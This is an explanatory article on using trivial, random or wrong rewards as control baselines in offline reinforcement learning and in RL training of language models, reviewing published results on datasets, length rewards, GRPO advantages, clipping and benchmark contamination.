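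Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with more than 20% degradation, so that a learned reward would have enough room to improve on an uninformative one. They selected five: both Maze2D datasets, Flow-merge-random (a simulation of traffic joining a highway), HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-complete (a robot arm that handles kitchen objects).

The stored data explains the Maze2D results. The agent has to move a ball to one particular target, but the data shows a ball travelling to many randomly chosen places, so an agent that copies the data wanders around the maze. In HalfCheetah-medium, nearly all the data shows a robot running forward fairly well, so copying it gets most of the available score.

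The average reward also did better than zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, most clearly on Hopper-random. This is expected from the AWR weights, because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls. On HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, the average reward did better than zero reward on three datasets and worse on two.

### Problems with the degradation percentage

The degradation percentage depends heavily on its denominator. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported the same scores but divided by the absolute value of the true-reward score. Degradation was 46% for Maze2D-umaze but 539% for HalfCheetah-random, because the latter's true-reward score of 11.0 is so close to zero.

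The 2023 formula avoids percentages in the hundreds but can make a gap look small when random actions score very badly. On HalfCheetah-random, the agent trained on the true reward scored 59.3 points higher than the one trained on the best trivial reward. That gap is nearly the whole range between the three trained agents, but only a fifth of the distance to the random policy's score of −285.8. Random actions waste a lot of effort, so an agent could make up much of that distance just by keeping still.

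The same five datasets passed in both versions, but each version had a borderline case. In 2021 the threshold was 25%, and Kitchen-complete had exactly 25.0%. In 2023 the threshold was 20%, and the published scores for HalfCheetah-random give 19.98%.

Some Kitchen figures are also inconsistent. Kitchen-complete shows 25% even though the true and zero rewards both score 0.3, but this could be due to rounding, since the scores have only one decimal place. Rounding can't explain Kitchen-mixed, where the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3. The formula gives zero for those scores, not 16.7%, so either a score or the percentage must be wrong.

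A more serious problem is that a degradation of zero can mean the algorithm failed with every reward. With the true reward, AWR scored 4,096 on HalfCheetah-medium but only 468 on HalfCheetah-expert, where the data is much better and another algorithm, BEAR, scored 11,329. Unlike AWR's result, BEAR's results show that a trivial reward is enough to match an expert, because BEAR still scored 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zeros.

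Shin and colleagues ran three other algorithms, but the results in the appendix use the 2021 denominator. The next table gives the scores for all four algorithms under the 2023 formula.

| Dataset | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 87% | 81% | 32% | 75% |
| Maze2D-medium | 86% | 74% | 0% | 71% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 20% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 96% |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 5% | 6% | 14% | 73% |
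| HalfCheetah-medium | 3% | 12% | 6% | 7% |
| Hopper-random | 0% | 0.2% | 3% | 48% |
| Hopper-medium | 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

A dataset is a good test of rewards only for an algorithm that can learn from it with the true reward. HalfCheetah-random looks excellent for testing rewards with CQL and useless with BCQ or BEAR because CQL scored 3,141 there with the true reward, while the other three algorithms scored between −0.6 and 11. BEAR's zero on Maze2D-medium also reflects a failure to learn, since its score with the true reward (18.6) was worse than that of random actions.

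### Comparing the learned reward with the trivial ones

Shin and colleagues then trained AWR on rewards learned from comparisons. A program made each comparison by choosing the clip with the higher true return. The resulting scores can be compared with the trivial-reward scores on a scale where the random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Dataset | Best trivial reward | Learned reward |
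|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 13 | 94 |
| Maze2D-medium | −11 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 80 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper-medium | 104 | 94 |

On Hopper-medium, the learned reward did slightly worse than a constant reward. On HalfCheetah-medium, it beat the trivial reward by 6 points, but that lead is hard to interpret with three seeds. The Maze2D results are strong evidence that the learned reward contained information about the target. Without the trivial-reward column, the learned reward would look about equally good on all five datasets.

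They also designed new tasks in which one dataset serves several goals. For one set of tasks, they recorded 1,000 random episodes of a modified CartPole that always lasts 200 steps, so the pole can swing all the way round. From this data they trained one agent to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it counterclockwise.

| Goal | Steps achieved in the data | Steps achieved by the trained agent |
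|---|---|---|
| Balance | 23 | 111 |
| Spin clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spin counterclockwise | 72 | 190 |

A trivial reward can't pass a test like this because it doesn't depend on the goal. It trains the same policy whichever way the pole is supposed to spin.

### Training on the opposite of the true reward

Copying can't fully explain how well agents perform when trained offline on trivial rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true reward with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its own negative, which penalizes everything the task is supposed to reward. They trained agents that did far better than the data they learned from, even with rewards that were wrong at every step.

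The experiments covered five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably *pessimistic*, meaning they assume the worst about anything the data doesn't cover. IQL and CQL are popular and also cautious in practice. The decision transformer predicts which action would lead to a requested return and doesn't explicitly maximize anything.

The table shows scores on Hopper-medium, averaged over ten seeds, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play. The policies that produced the data averaged 44.3, and behavioural cloning scored 53.3.

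| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Decision transformer | 62.4 | not run | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |

ATAC did slightly better with each of the wrong rewards than with the true one. It learned to stay up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps with any of them, although the episodes in the data averaged 457 steps.

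The column with falls removed is needed for a fair comparison because Li and colleagues deleted the steps on which the robot falls from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets before training on wrong rewards, but kept them in the main true-reward runs. Deleting these steps made little difference for ATAC and PSPI but a large one for CQL. On Walker2d-medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and the falls kept, 2.1 with the true reward and the falls removed, and 2.0 with zero rewards and the falls removed. Removing the falls, rather than the true reward, therefore seems to explain the low score with zero rewards.

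Tuning probably helped the wrong rewards too. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of the algorithm's pessimism (except for the decision transformer) and kept the one with the best true score. This is fair to all the rewards, but someone without the true reward couldn't choose the setting that way.

The results for ATAC on other datasets show where wrong rewards stop working.

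| Dataset | Data | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d-expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
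| HalfCheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The reward hardly matters when the stored data comes from an expert, but it matters a great deal when the data comes from many different policies, as in Hopper-medium-replay, or mixes medium and expert play.

The second group of tests used 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 episodes from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with noise added to its actions. They then measured how often the trained agents succeeded with new goals. When inserting a peg into a hole, cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zeros, 83% with random rewards and 92% with negated ones. IQL fell from 60% with the true reward to 11% with the negated one, and neither CQL nor the decision transformer exceeded 8% with any reward.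 Wrong rewards did worse on some other tasks. ATAC opened a drawer in 72% of attempts with the true reward but 35% with zeros, and cloning succeeded in 88%.

### Why an agent might survive without a reward for it

Li and colleagues argue that these results require both a pessimistic algorithm and data in which staying in familiar states happens to mean doing well. They illustrate this with a small grid containing a key and some lava. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. The recorded behavior is mediocre. Each recording ends if the agent hits the lava and otherwise continues until time runs out. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever.

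Cloning fails on this data because it copies the bad moves along with the good ones. An agent trained with a pessimistic algorithm reaches the key with any of the three wrong rewards. The algorithm starts every state at the worst possible value and raises that value only as far as the data supports. It also subtracts a penalty from each action's value in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the data records that action in that state. An action recorded 100 times gets a tenth of the penalty of one recorded once.

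Suppose, for simplicity, that rewards never fall below −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the worst possible value is −100. With the negated reward, touching the lava earns a reward of +1. But the recordings stop there, so the algorithm assumes that the worst follows and values the move at $1 - 0.99 \times 100 = -98$. Touching the key gives a reward of −1, but the data shows that the agent can stay there indefinitely, so the value is about −1. The agent therefore goes to the key, even though the reward for touching it is negative.

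More generally, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves roughly as though its reward were

$$\tilde r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the dataset, $c$ is 1 for an action that the data doesn't cover in that state and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a large number. They call the resulting behaviour a "survival instinct". It differs from cloning because it looks ahead. An action may be common in the data but lead, a few steps later, to a place where the recordings break off. Cloning copies such an action and a pessimistic algorithm avoids it.

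This also explains why they deleted the falls. If the data marks a fall as the end of an episode, the algorithm can learn from the data that nothing follows, so it treats falling as a covered outcome. Once those steps are deleted, the states next to a fall lead to outcomes the data doesn't cover.

The theory predicts that agents will also avoid other dangers if the data leaves them out. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark by deleting every unsafe step and training on the rest. The results were comparable to those of specialized safe-learning algorithms, but ATAC stayed within the safety limit on only nine of the 16 datasets, according to the published figures. The proof assumes that some safe policy can stay within the data and that the algorithm can find it. These assumptions may not have held for the other seven datasets.

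### Length bias

Behavior that stays within the recorded data often performs well because people stop a recording when a robot falls or fails to reach a goal in time. Li and colleagues use the term *length bias* for data in which longer trajectories come closer to the best possible return. In Hopper-medium, a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length. The bias is weaker in the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, and HalfCheetah has none because every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

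In Meta-World, the successful recordings are the short ones, because they end when the robot reaches the goal. Li and colleagues treat the goal as a state the agent can stay in forever, so a successful recording counts as endless and a failed one as 500 steps long. To get this effect, they had to change the benchmark, which originally ran every episode for 500 steps even after a success. They say that such data generally wouldn't have the bias.

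A surviving agent doesn't necessarily do the task. On Hopper-medium-replay, PSPI scored 101.4 with the true reward, 32.4 with a reward of zero and 31.0 with the negated reward, and the robot stayed up for the full 1,000 steps in all three cases. Standing still for a whole episode scores about 31, so the agents trained on the two wrong rewards probably did little more than stand still. The data contained several ways to stay up, and neither of those rewards favoured hopping. ATAC seems to have learned the same behaviour on Hopper-random with the negated reward, where it scored 30.5 and its episodes lasted 959 steps.

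To measure how much a dataset helps an agent with the wrong reward, Li and colleagues propose this score:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\right)}$$

Here $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true scores of agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If we take 100 as the best return, ATAC's worst result on Hopper-medium is 91.5, so the score is $100/(100 - 91.5)$, or about 12. On HalfCheetah-medium the score is $100/58.6$, or 1.7. On Walker2d-expert even the worst result is above 100, so the score is infinite.

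The score is less suitable for deciding whether a dataset can test a learned reward, because it leaves out how well the algorithm does with the true reward. HalfCheetah-medium and HalfCheetah-medium-expert both get 1.7 with ATAC. But the true reward beats the best wrong reward by only 8 points on the first dataset and by 45 on the second, so a good learned reward can outperform the wrong ones by much more on medium-expert data. The score also uses the worst of the three wrong rewards, whereas a learned reward should have to beat the best one. Shin and colleagues' formula is better on both points.

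### How this differs from online training

An agent that learns online from a constant reward can only learn to prolong or shorten its episodes. The offline algorithm ATAC, however, learned to keep Hopper upright when every reward in its data was zero, and even when the rewards were negated. Negated rewards would probably teach an online agent to fall over at once.

Running every episode to the same length, the usual remedy in online experiments, also fails here. HalfCheetah episodes already have a fixed length, but ATAC scored 92.4 on HalfCheetah-expert with every reward set to zero, against 94.0 with the true reward. The information about how to act came from the recorded actions, so an experimenter has to change the data to remove it.

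Comparing these results with behavioural cloning helps to separate the effect of copying the data from the effect of pessimism. On HalfCheetah-expert, cloning scored 92.9, so copying accounts for the whole result with zero rewards. On Hopper-medium, cloning scored 53.3 and ATAC with zero rewards scored 94.0. The extra 41 points must come from something else in ATAC, most likely its pessimism.

### Choosing a dataset

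Shin and colleagues recommend testing learned rewards on datasets where trivial rewards do clearly worse than the true one. In their experiments, these were datasets of random data or data from many tasks. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, because otherwise a good score could come from the algorithm's pessimism and helpful data. They also want benchmark designers to decide deliberately whether a dataset should be biased in this way.

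Some checks need no training. Plotting score against length for the recorded trajectories shows whether the data has a length bias. If all the trajectories score well, copying them will probably be enough. If they have similar lengths but very different scores, as in HalfCheetah-medium-expert, the agent is more likely to need a reward to tell them apart.

The next step is to train agents on the true reward, a reward of zero and the dataset's average reward, and to run behavioural cloning alongside them. If the agent trained on the true reward scores poorly, the test can't distinguish a good reward from a bad one with that dataset and algorithm. The published results should include raw scores, since a degradation percentage can hide a failure to learn. Where the data allows it, using the same data for two opposite goals, like the clockwise and counterclockwise poles, is an even better test.

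Both sets of recommendations date from 2023, but they also apply to offline reward-learning papers from 2025 and 2026. A paper that reports only the learned and true rewards on Hopper-medium, for example, leaves out the recommended runs, and a near tie between the two would be little evidence of the learned reward's quality.

Diverse data is a better test of a reward, but it can be a worse choice for someone who just wants a working robot. Li and colleagues point out that wide coverage gives the agent more ways to stay close to the recorded data, including useless ones, so mistakes in the reward do more damage. But with narrow data, a pessimistic agent may reproduce unwanted biases in the recorded behaviour even after someone corrects the reward.

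## The same check in training language models

Trivial rewards can also serve as controls when developers train language models with reinforcement learning. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its response to a prompt is an episode, and each token is a step. The episode terminates when the model produces a special end-of-text token, and a length limit truncates it if the model doesn't produce one first. The counterpart of the live-long baseline gives +1 per token, so longer responses earn more. Without discounting, a 200-token response earns twice as much as a 100-token one.

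In Breakout, an agent needs skill to keep the episode going, but a language model only has to avoid the end-of-text token. With a reward of +1 per token, it would probably learn to ramble until it reached the length limit, much as an agent in Seaquest can keep the episode going by leaving its submarine at the surface. A language model usually receives a single score for the whole response, so a positive score doesn't by itself favour longer text. A learned reward can still encourage length by scoring longer responses higher.

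### A reward based only on length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the benefit of a learned reward they could get by rewarding length alone. They started with versions of Llama-7B already trained to imitate good responses. They fitted a reward model to pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, then used PPO to train the language model on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

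The check used three datasets. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, compared by people. Stack has answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model was instructed to write a better response and a worse one.

For the control, they replaced the reward model with a formula that uses only the length of the response $y$ and a target length $L$:

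$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

A response of the target length earns 1, one half as long earns 0.5, and one twice as long earns 0. The target removes the incentive to ramble. But the researchers chose the targets (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD) because they lengthened responses without making them too long, so the control contained a little information about the task.

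Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model on 500 new prompts per dataset. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50%, 100 tokens | 50%, 203 tokens | 50%, 59 tokens |
| Learned reward | 58%, 230 tokens | 58%, 257 tokens | 63%, 94 tokens |
| Length reward | 56%, 118 tokens | 59%, 252 tokens | 64%, 98 tokens |
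| Length reward, no drift penalty | 53%, 167 tokens | 58%, 248 tokens | 51%, 163 tokens |
| Longest of 8 untrained responses | 48%, 141 tokens | 57%, 249 tokens | 52%, 117 tokens |

The length reward reproduced 6 of the learned reward's 8 points of improvement on WebGPT and all of its improvement on the other two datasets.

Extra length can't fully explain the improvement, though. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer text than training with the length reward did, but hardly any improvement. Removing the drift penalty also made the responses longer and worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive text. The penalty alone couldn't have produced the improvement, because the starting model hasn't drifted and already has the lowest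 possible penalty.

They also compared responses of similar length, much as Brown, Coleman and colleagues compared equal-length clips of Space Invaders. They sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the learned reward rose within each bin during training. These rises accounted for only 2% of the total increase on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Training had lengthened the responses so much that few bins on WebGPT and Stack contained responses from both before and after. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack.

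The reward models exaggerated a mild preference for longer responses in the data. A rule that always picks the longer response would agree with 56% of the preferences in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and learned reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

A learned reward can do better than this. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that longer responses didn't win more often than shorter ones, the trained model's responses averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's. The annotators still preferred them to the responses of the model trained on the original learned reward 57% of the time. The same change made the RLCD model worse, with a win rate of 44%.

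### Correcting the judge for length

The simulated annotators may themselves prefer long answers, in which case both rewards did well partly because of a flaw in the test. Later evaluations try to correct for this preference, and the best-known correction comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). It applies to a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against those of a baseline model. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the method fits a formula to predict the judge's choice from the prompt, the model being tested and the difference in length, then calculates a win rate with the effect of length removed. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

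Correcting for length can also remove too much, since a longer answer is sometimes better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested this with GPT-4 responses written in different styles. Detailed responses that aimed at quality won 67% of comparisons judged by humans, 70% with the automatic judge and 49% after the length correction. Concise responses won 11%, 16% and 35%, respectively. Some gap between the human and corrected results is expected, because the human judges saw the responses at their original lengths, while the correction estimates preferences at equal length.

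The same paper proposes comparing each response with a reference answer of similar length instead. Human and automatic win rates then differed by only about one percentage point. Either correction would make the length reward a weaker control, and beating it would be a better test of a learned reward.

### Why equal rewards teach nothing in GRPO

Language models that solve maths problems often learn from a program that rewards correct final answers. This reward isn't learned, but we can still ask whether the model improves because the reward identifies correct answers. Giving every response a reward of 1 can't work as a control in *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this kind of training.

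GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the group. The *advantage* of response $i$, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a model writes four responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and only the first is correct. If a correct response gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each of the others has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The table shows the same calculation for other rewards.

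| Reward | 100 tokens, correct | 200 tokens, wrong | 300 tokens, wrong | 400 tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 for every response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if wrong | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Coin tosses that give 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 per token | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

If every response gets the same reward, whatever its size or sign, each reward equals the mean and the differences from the mean are zero. (Code usually adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A reward of 1 per token does train the model, because the responses differ in length.

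A random reward can replace the constant one as a baseline. If a coin toss sets the reward for each of four responses, all four rewards match one time in eight, and those responses produce no update. Otherwise, training makes some responses more likely and others less likely, regardless of quality. Each response is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage, so one would expect the updates to cancel out over time.

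Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If all four responses are wrong and the shortest gets a bonus of 0.01, its advantage is again 1.73. *EFRame* (2025) warns that side rewards for length or format dominate the update when a group is entirely right or entirely wrong. On problems that are too hard or too easy for the model, a tiny length bonus can therefore affect the update as much as a large trivial reward would.

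Even a correct reward can reinforce lucky guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a single correct response in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 when half the group is correct. That single correct response may be a guess. For example, a model that can work out the answer to a four-option question 5% of the time and otherwise guesses is right about 29% of the time, and more than four-fifths of its correct answers are guesses.

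### Training on random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) that random rewards could produce most of the improvement that correct rewards do. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with GRPO for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
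|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong | The most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward reproduced 74% of the gain from correct rewards, and the wrong reward 83%. Unlike the random reward, which is assigned by coin toss, the wrong reward may contain some useful information, because many wrong answers are close to the right one and the model has to give a readable answer to get any reward.

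Reward probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30% and even 0.1% all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. A probability of zero, which makes the reward constant, led to no gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with groups of 16 responses. At that group size, a 0.1% probability means that only about one group in 63 receives any reward.

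Shao and colleagues then trained eight models from outside the Qwen2.5-Math series. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward that wasn't random, including the wrong one. Both versions of OLMo2 changed little with random, wrong and format rewards, and improved substantially only with correct ones. Llama models mostly either didn't improve or got worse with the uninformative rewards.

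The comparison therefore depends on the model, as it depends on the environment in games. A large gain in OLMo2 is good evidence that the reward's information about correct answers mattered, but a large gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence. Shao and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested several models with two published training methods that use very little correct information, with large gains for Qwen and few for other models.

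### Habits the model already had

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It answered 60.9% of problems correctly when it wrote code. Shao and colleagues report both 28% and 35% for its accuracy without code. After training on random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of responses. They argue that training made a useful behavior more common without teaching the model any new mathematics.

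They tested this by making models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Accuracy fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and from 41.6% to 22.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The two models that got worse either don't write code on their own or write it badly, which would help explain why random rewards affect model families so differently.

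Writing code can't explain all of the improvement. When only responses without Python could earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. Other changes in the responses, such as less repetition, may also matter.

The starting score of 49.4% may also make the gains look larger than they are. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, and the paper describes one made of placeholder text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the official chat format substantially lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training returned the model to the score it could already reach without that format. An experimenter should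 try several prompts on the untrained model before crediting a reward with any improvement.

### A bias from clipping

The habits explanation leaves open why random rewards would strengthen a habit. One proposed cause is *clipping*, a safeguard in PPO and GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability.

With the common clipping limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6. Above 0.6, positive advantages can't raise the probability further, but negative ones can still lower it. Below 0.4, the reverse applies. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally common, so clipping pulls the probability back toward the band.

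A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has a clipping band from 0.68 to 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit. It can still fall below the lower limit, where clipping leaves only the updates that raise it. Over many rounds, random rewards should therefore make likely tokens more likely, including those that begin a block of Python.

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none produced a robust improvement over 650 steps. But runs without clipping were unstable, and some reached high scores by chance.

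Chen and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with the same model. Their runs without clipping often improved, and those with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that the model can't be learning from clipping.

Their calculation is less decisive than it looks because it compares only the sizes of the two effects. The larger one points in a random direction at each step and averages out to zero, so a much smaller effect that always points the same way could still matter over hundreds of steps. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence, since they show that clipping isn't required. Both groups' results would make sense if random rewards change the model unpredictably and clipping affects the odds of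 a good outcome, but neither experiment settles this. Shao and colleagues kept clipping as their explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most responses are already correct. They define damage as the total advantage that correct responses lose when a random reward replaces an accurate one. In a group of 16 responses, the average damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 0.94 when 15 are. Those figures equal the total advantage that an accurate reward would give the correct responses, so the random reward gives them none on average. The argument explains why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their scores rise.

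They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who attribute the reported gains to evaluation artifacts and details of the algorithms. In Oertell's experiments, random rewards didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

### Test problems the model may have memorised

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

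Random rewards could then raise the score by making the model more likely to recall answers it had memorised. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each kind. The model improved steadily with accurate rewards, but random rewards made training unstable, and the small gains on 5-step problems largely disappeared on 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

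This is good evidence that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general. It's weaker evidence that memorisation explains the gains on MATH-500, because the new problems differ in other ways. They require long calculations with precise decimals, and a habit that helps on ordinary maths problems may not help on these. The accurate reward also gave partial credit for close answers, unlike the usual reward of 0 or 1.

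The original experiments contain a similar clue. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' training data ended, uninformative rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while correct rewards had a clear advantage.

Chen and colleagues argue that memorisation doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because a version of Llama trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model also improved with them. In a run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed. However, they state that both the Llama base model and the model it was trained to imitate show signs of contamination on this benchmark. If the models were contaminated, the result doesn't rule out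 memorisation, although Wu and colleagues found only weak signs of it in Llama3.1-8B.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers in the model through which random or wrong rewards trigger memorised answers. Its tests count a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include a problem the model newly solved by writing code, so it is hard to separate memory from better use of an existing skill.

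Existing habits and memorised answers could both contribute, and clipping could strengthen either. A useful next experiment would be to train the same model on random rewards with clipping on and off, using many seeds, and test it on new problems similar to MATH-500 in style and difficulty. Using similar problems would avoid switching from word problems to long arithmetic.

### Where the comparison with games stops

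An agent rewarded for staying alive in Breakout learns a real skill, and the game's rules award points for it. The benefit of the length reward in *A Long Way to Go* depends much more on the judge. If people or simulated annotators stopped favouring longer answers, the same model could lose its advantage even if its responses stayed the same. An experimenter can check this without another training run by rescoring the saved responses with a judge that corrects for length.

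Random rewards don't depend on response length, so they aren't a survival bonus either. Success with them resembles offline training on zero rewards, where much of the ability comes from the stored data. For a language model, the counterpart of that data is the text it learned from before reinforcement learning. Changing how responses end wouldn't remove the effect of that text, but testing other model families and new problems can show how much the text contributes.

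The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both diverse model families and random or wrong rewards as diagnostic controls. For a maths reward, a format control is also worth running because it is easy to run and produced nearly half of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For a reward learned from preferences, the length reward is the more demanding control, and experimenters should tune its target length no more than they tune the learned reward.
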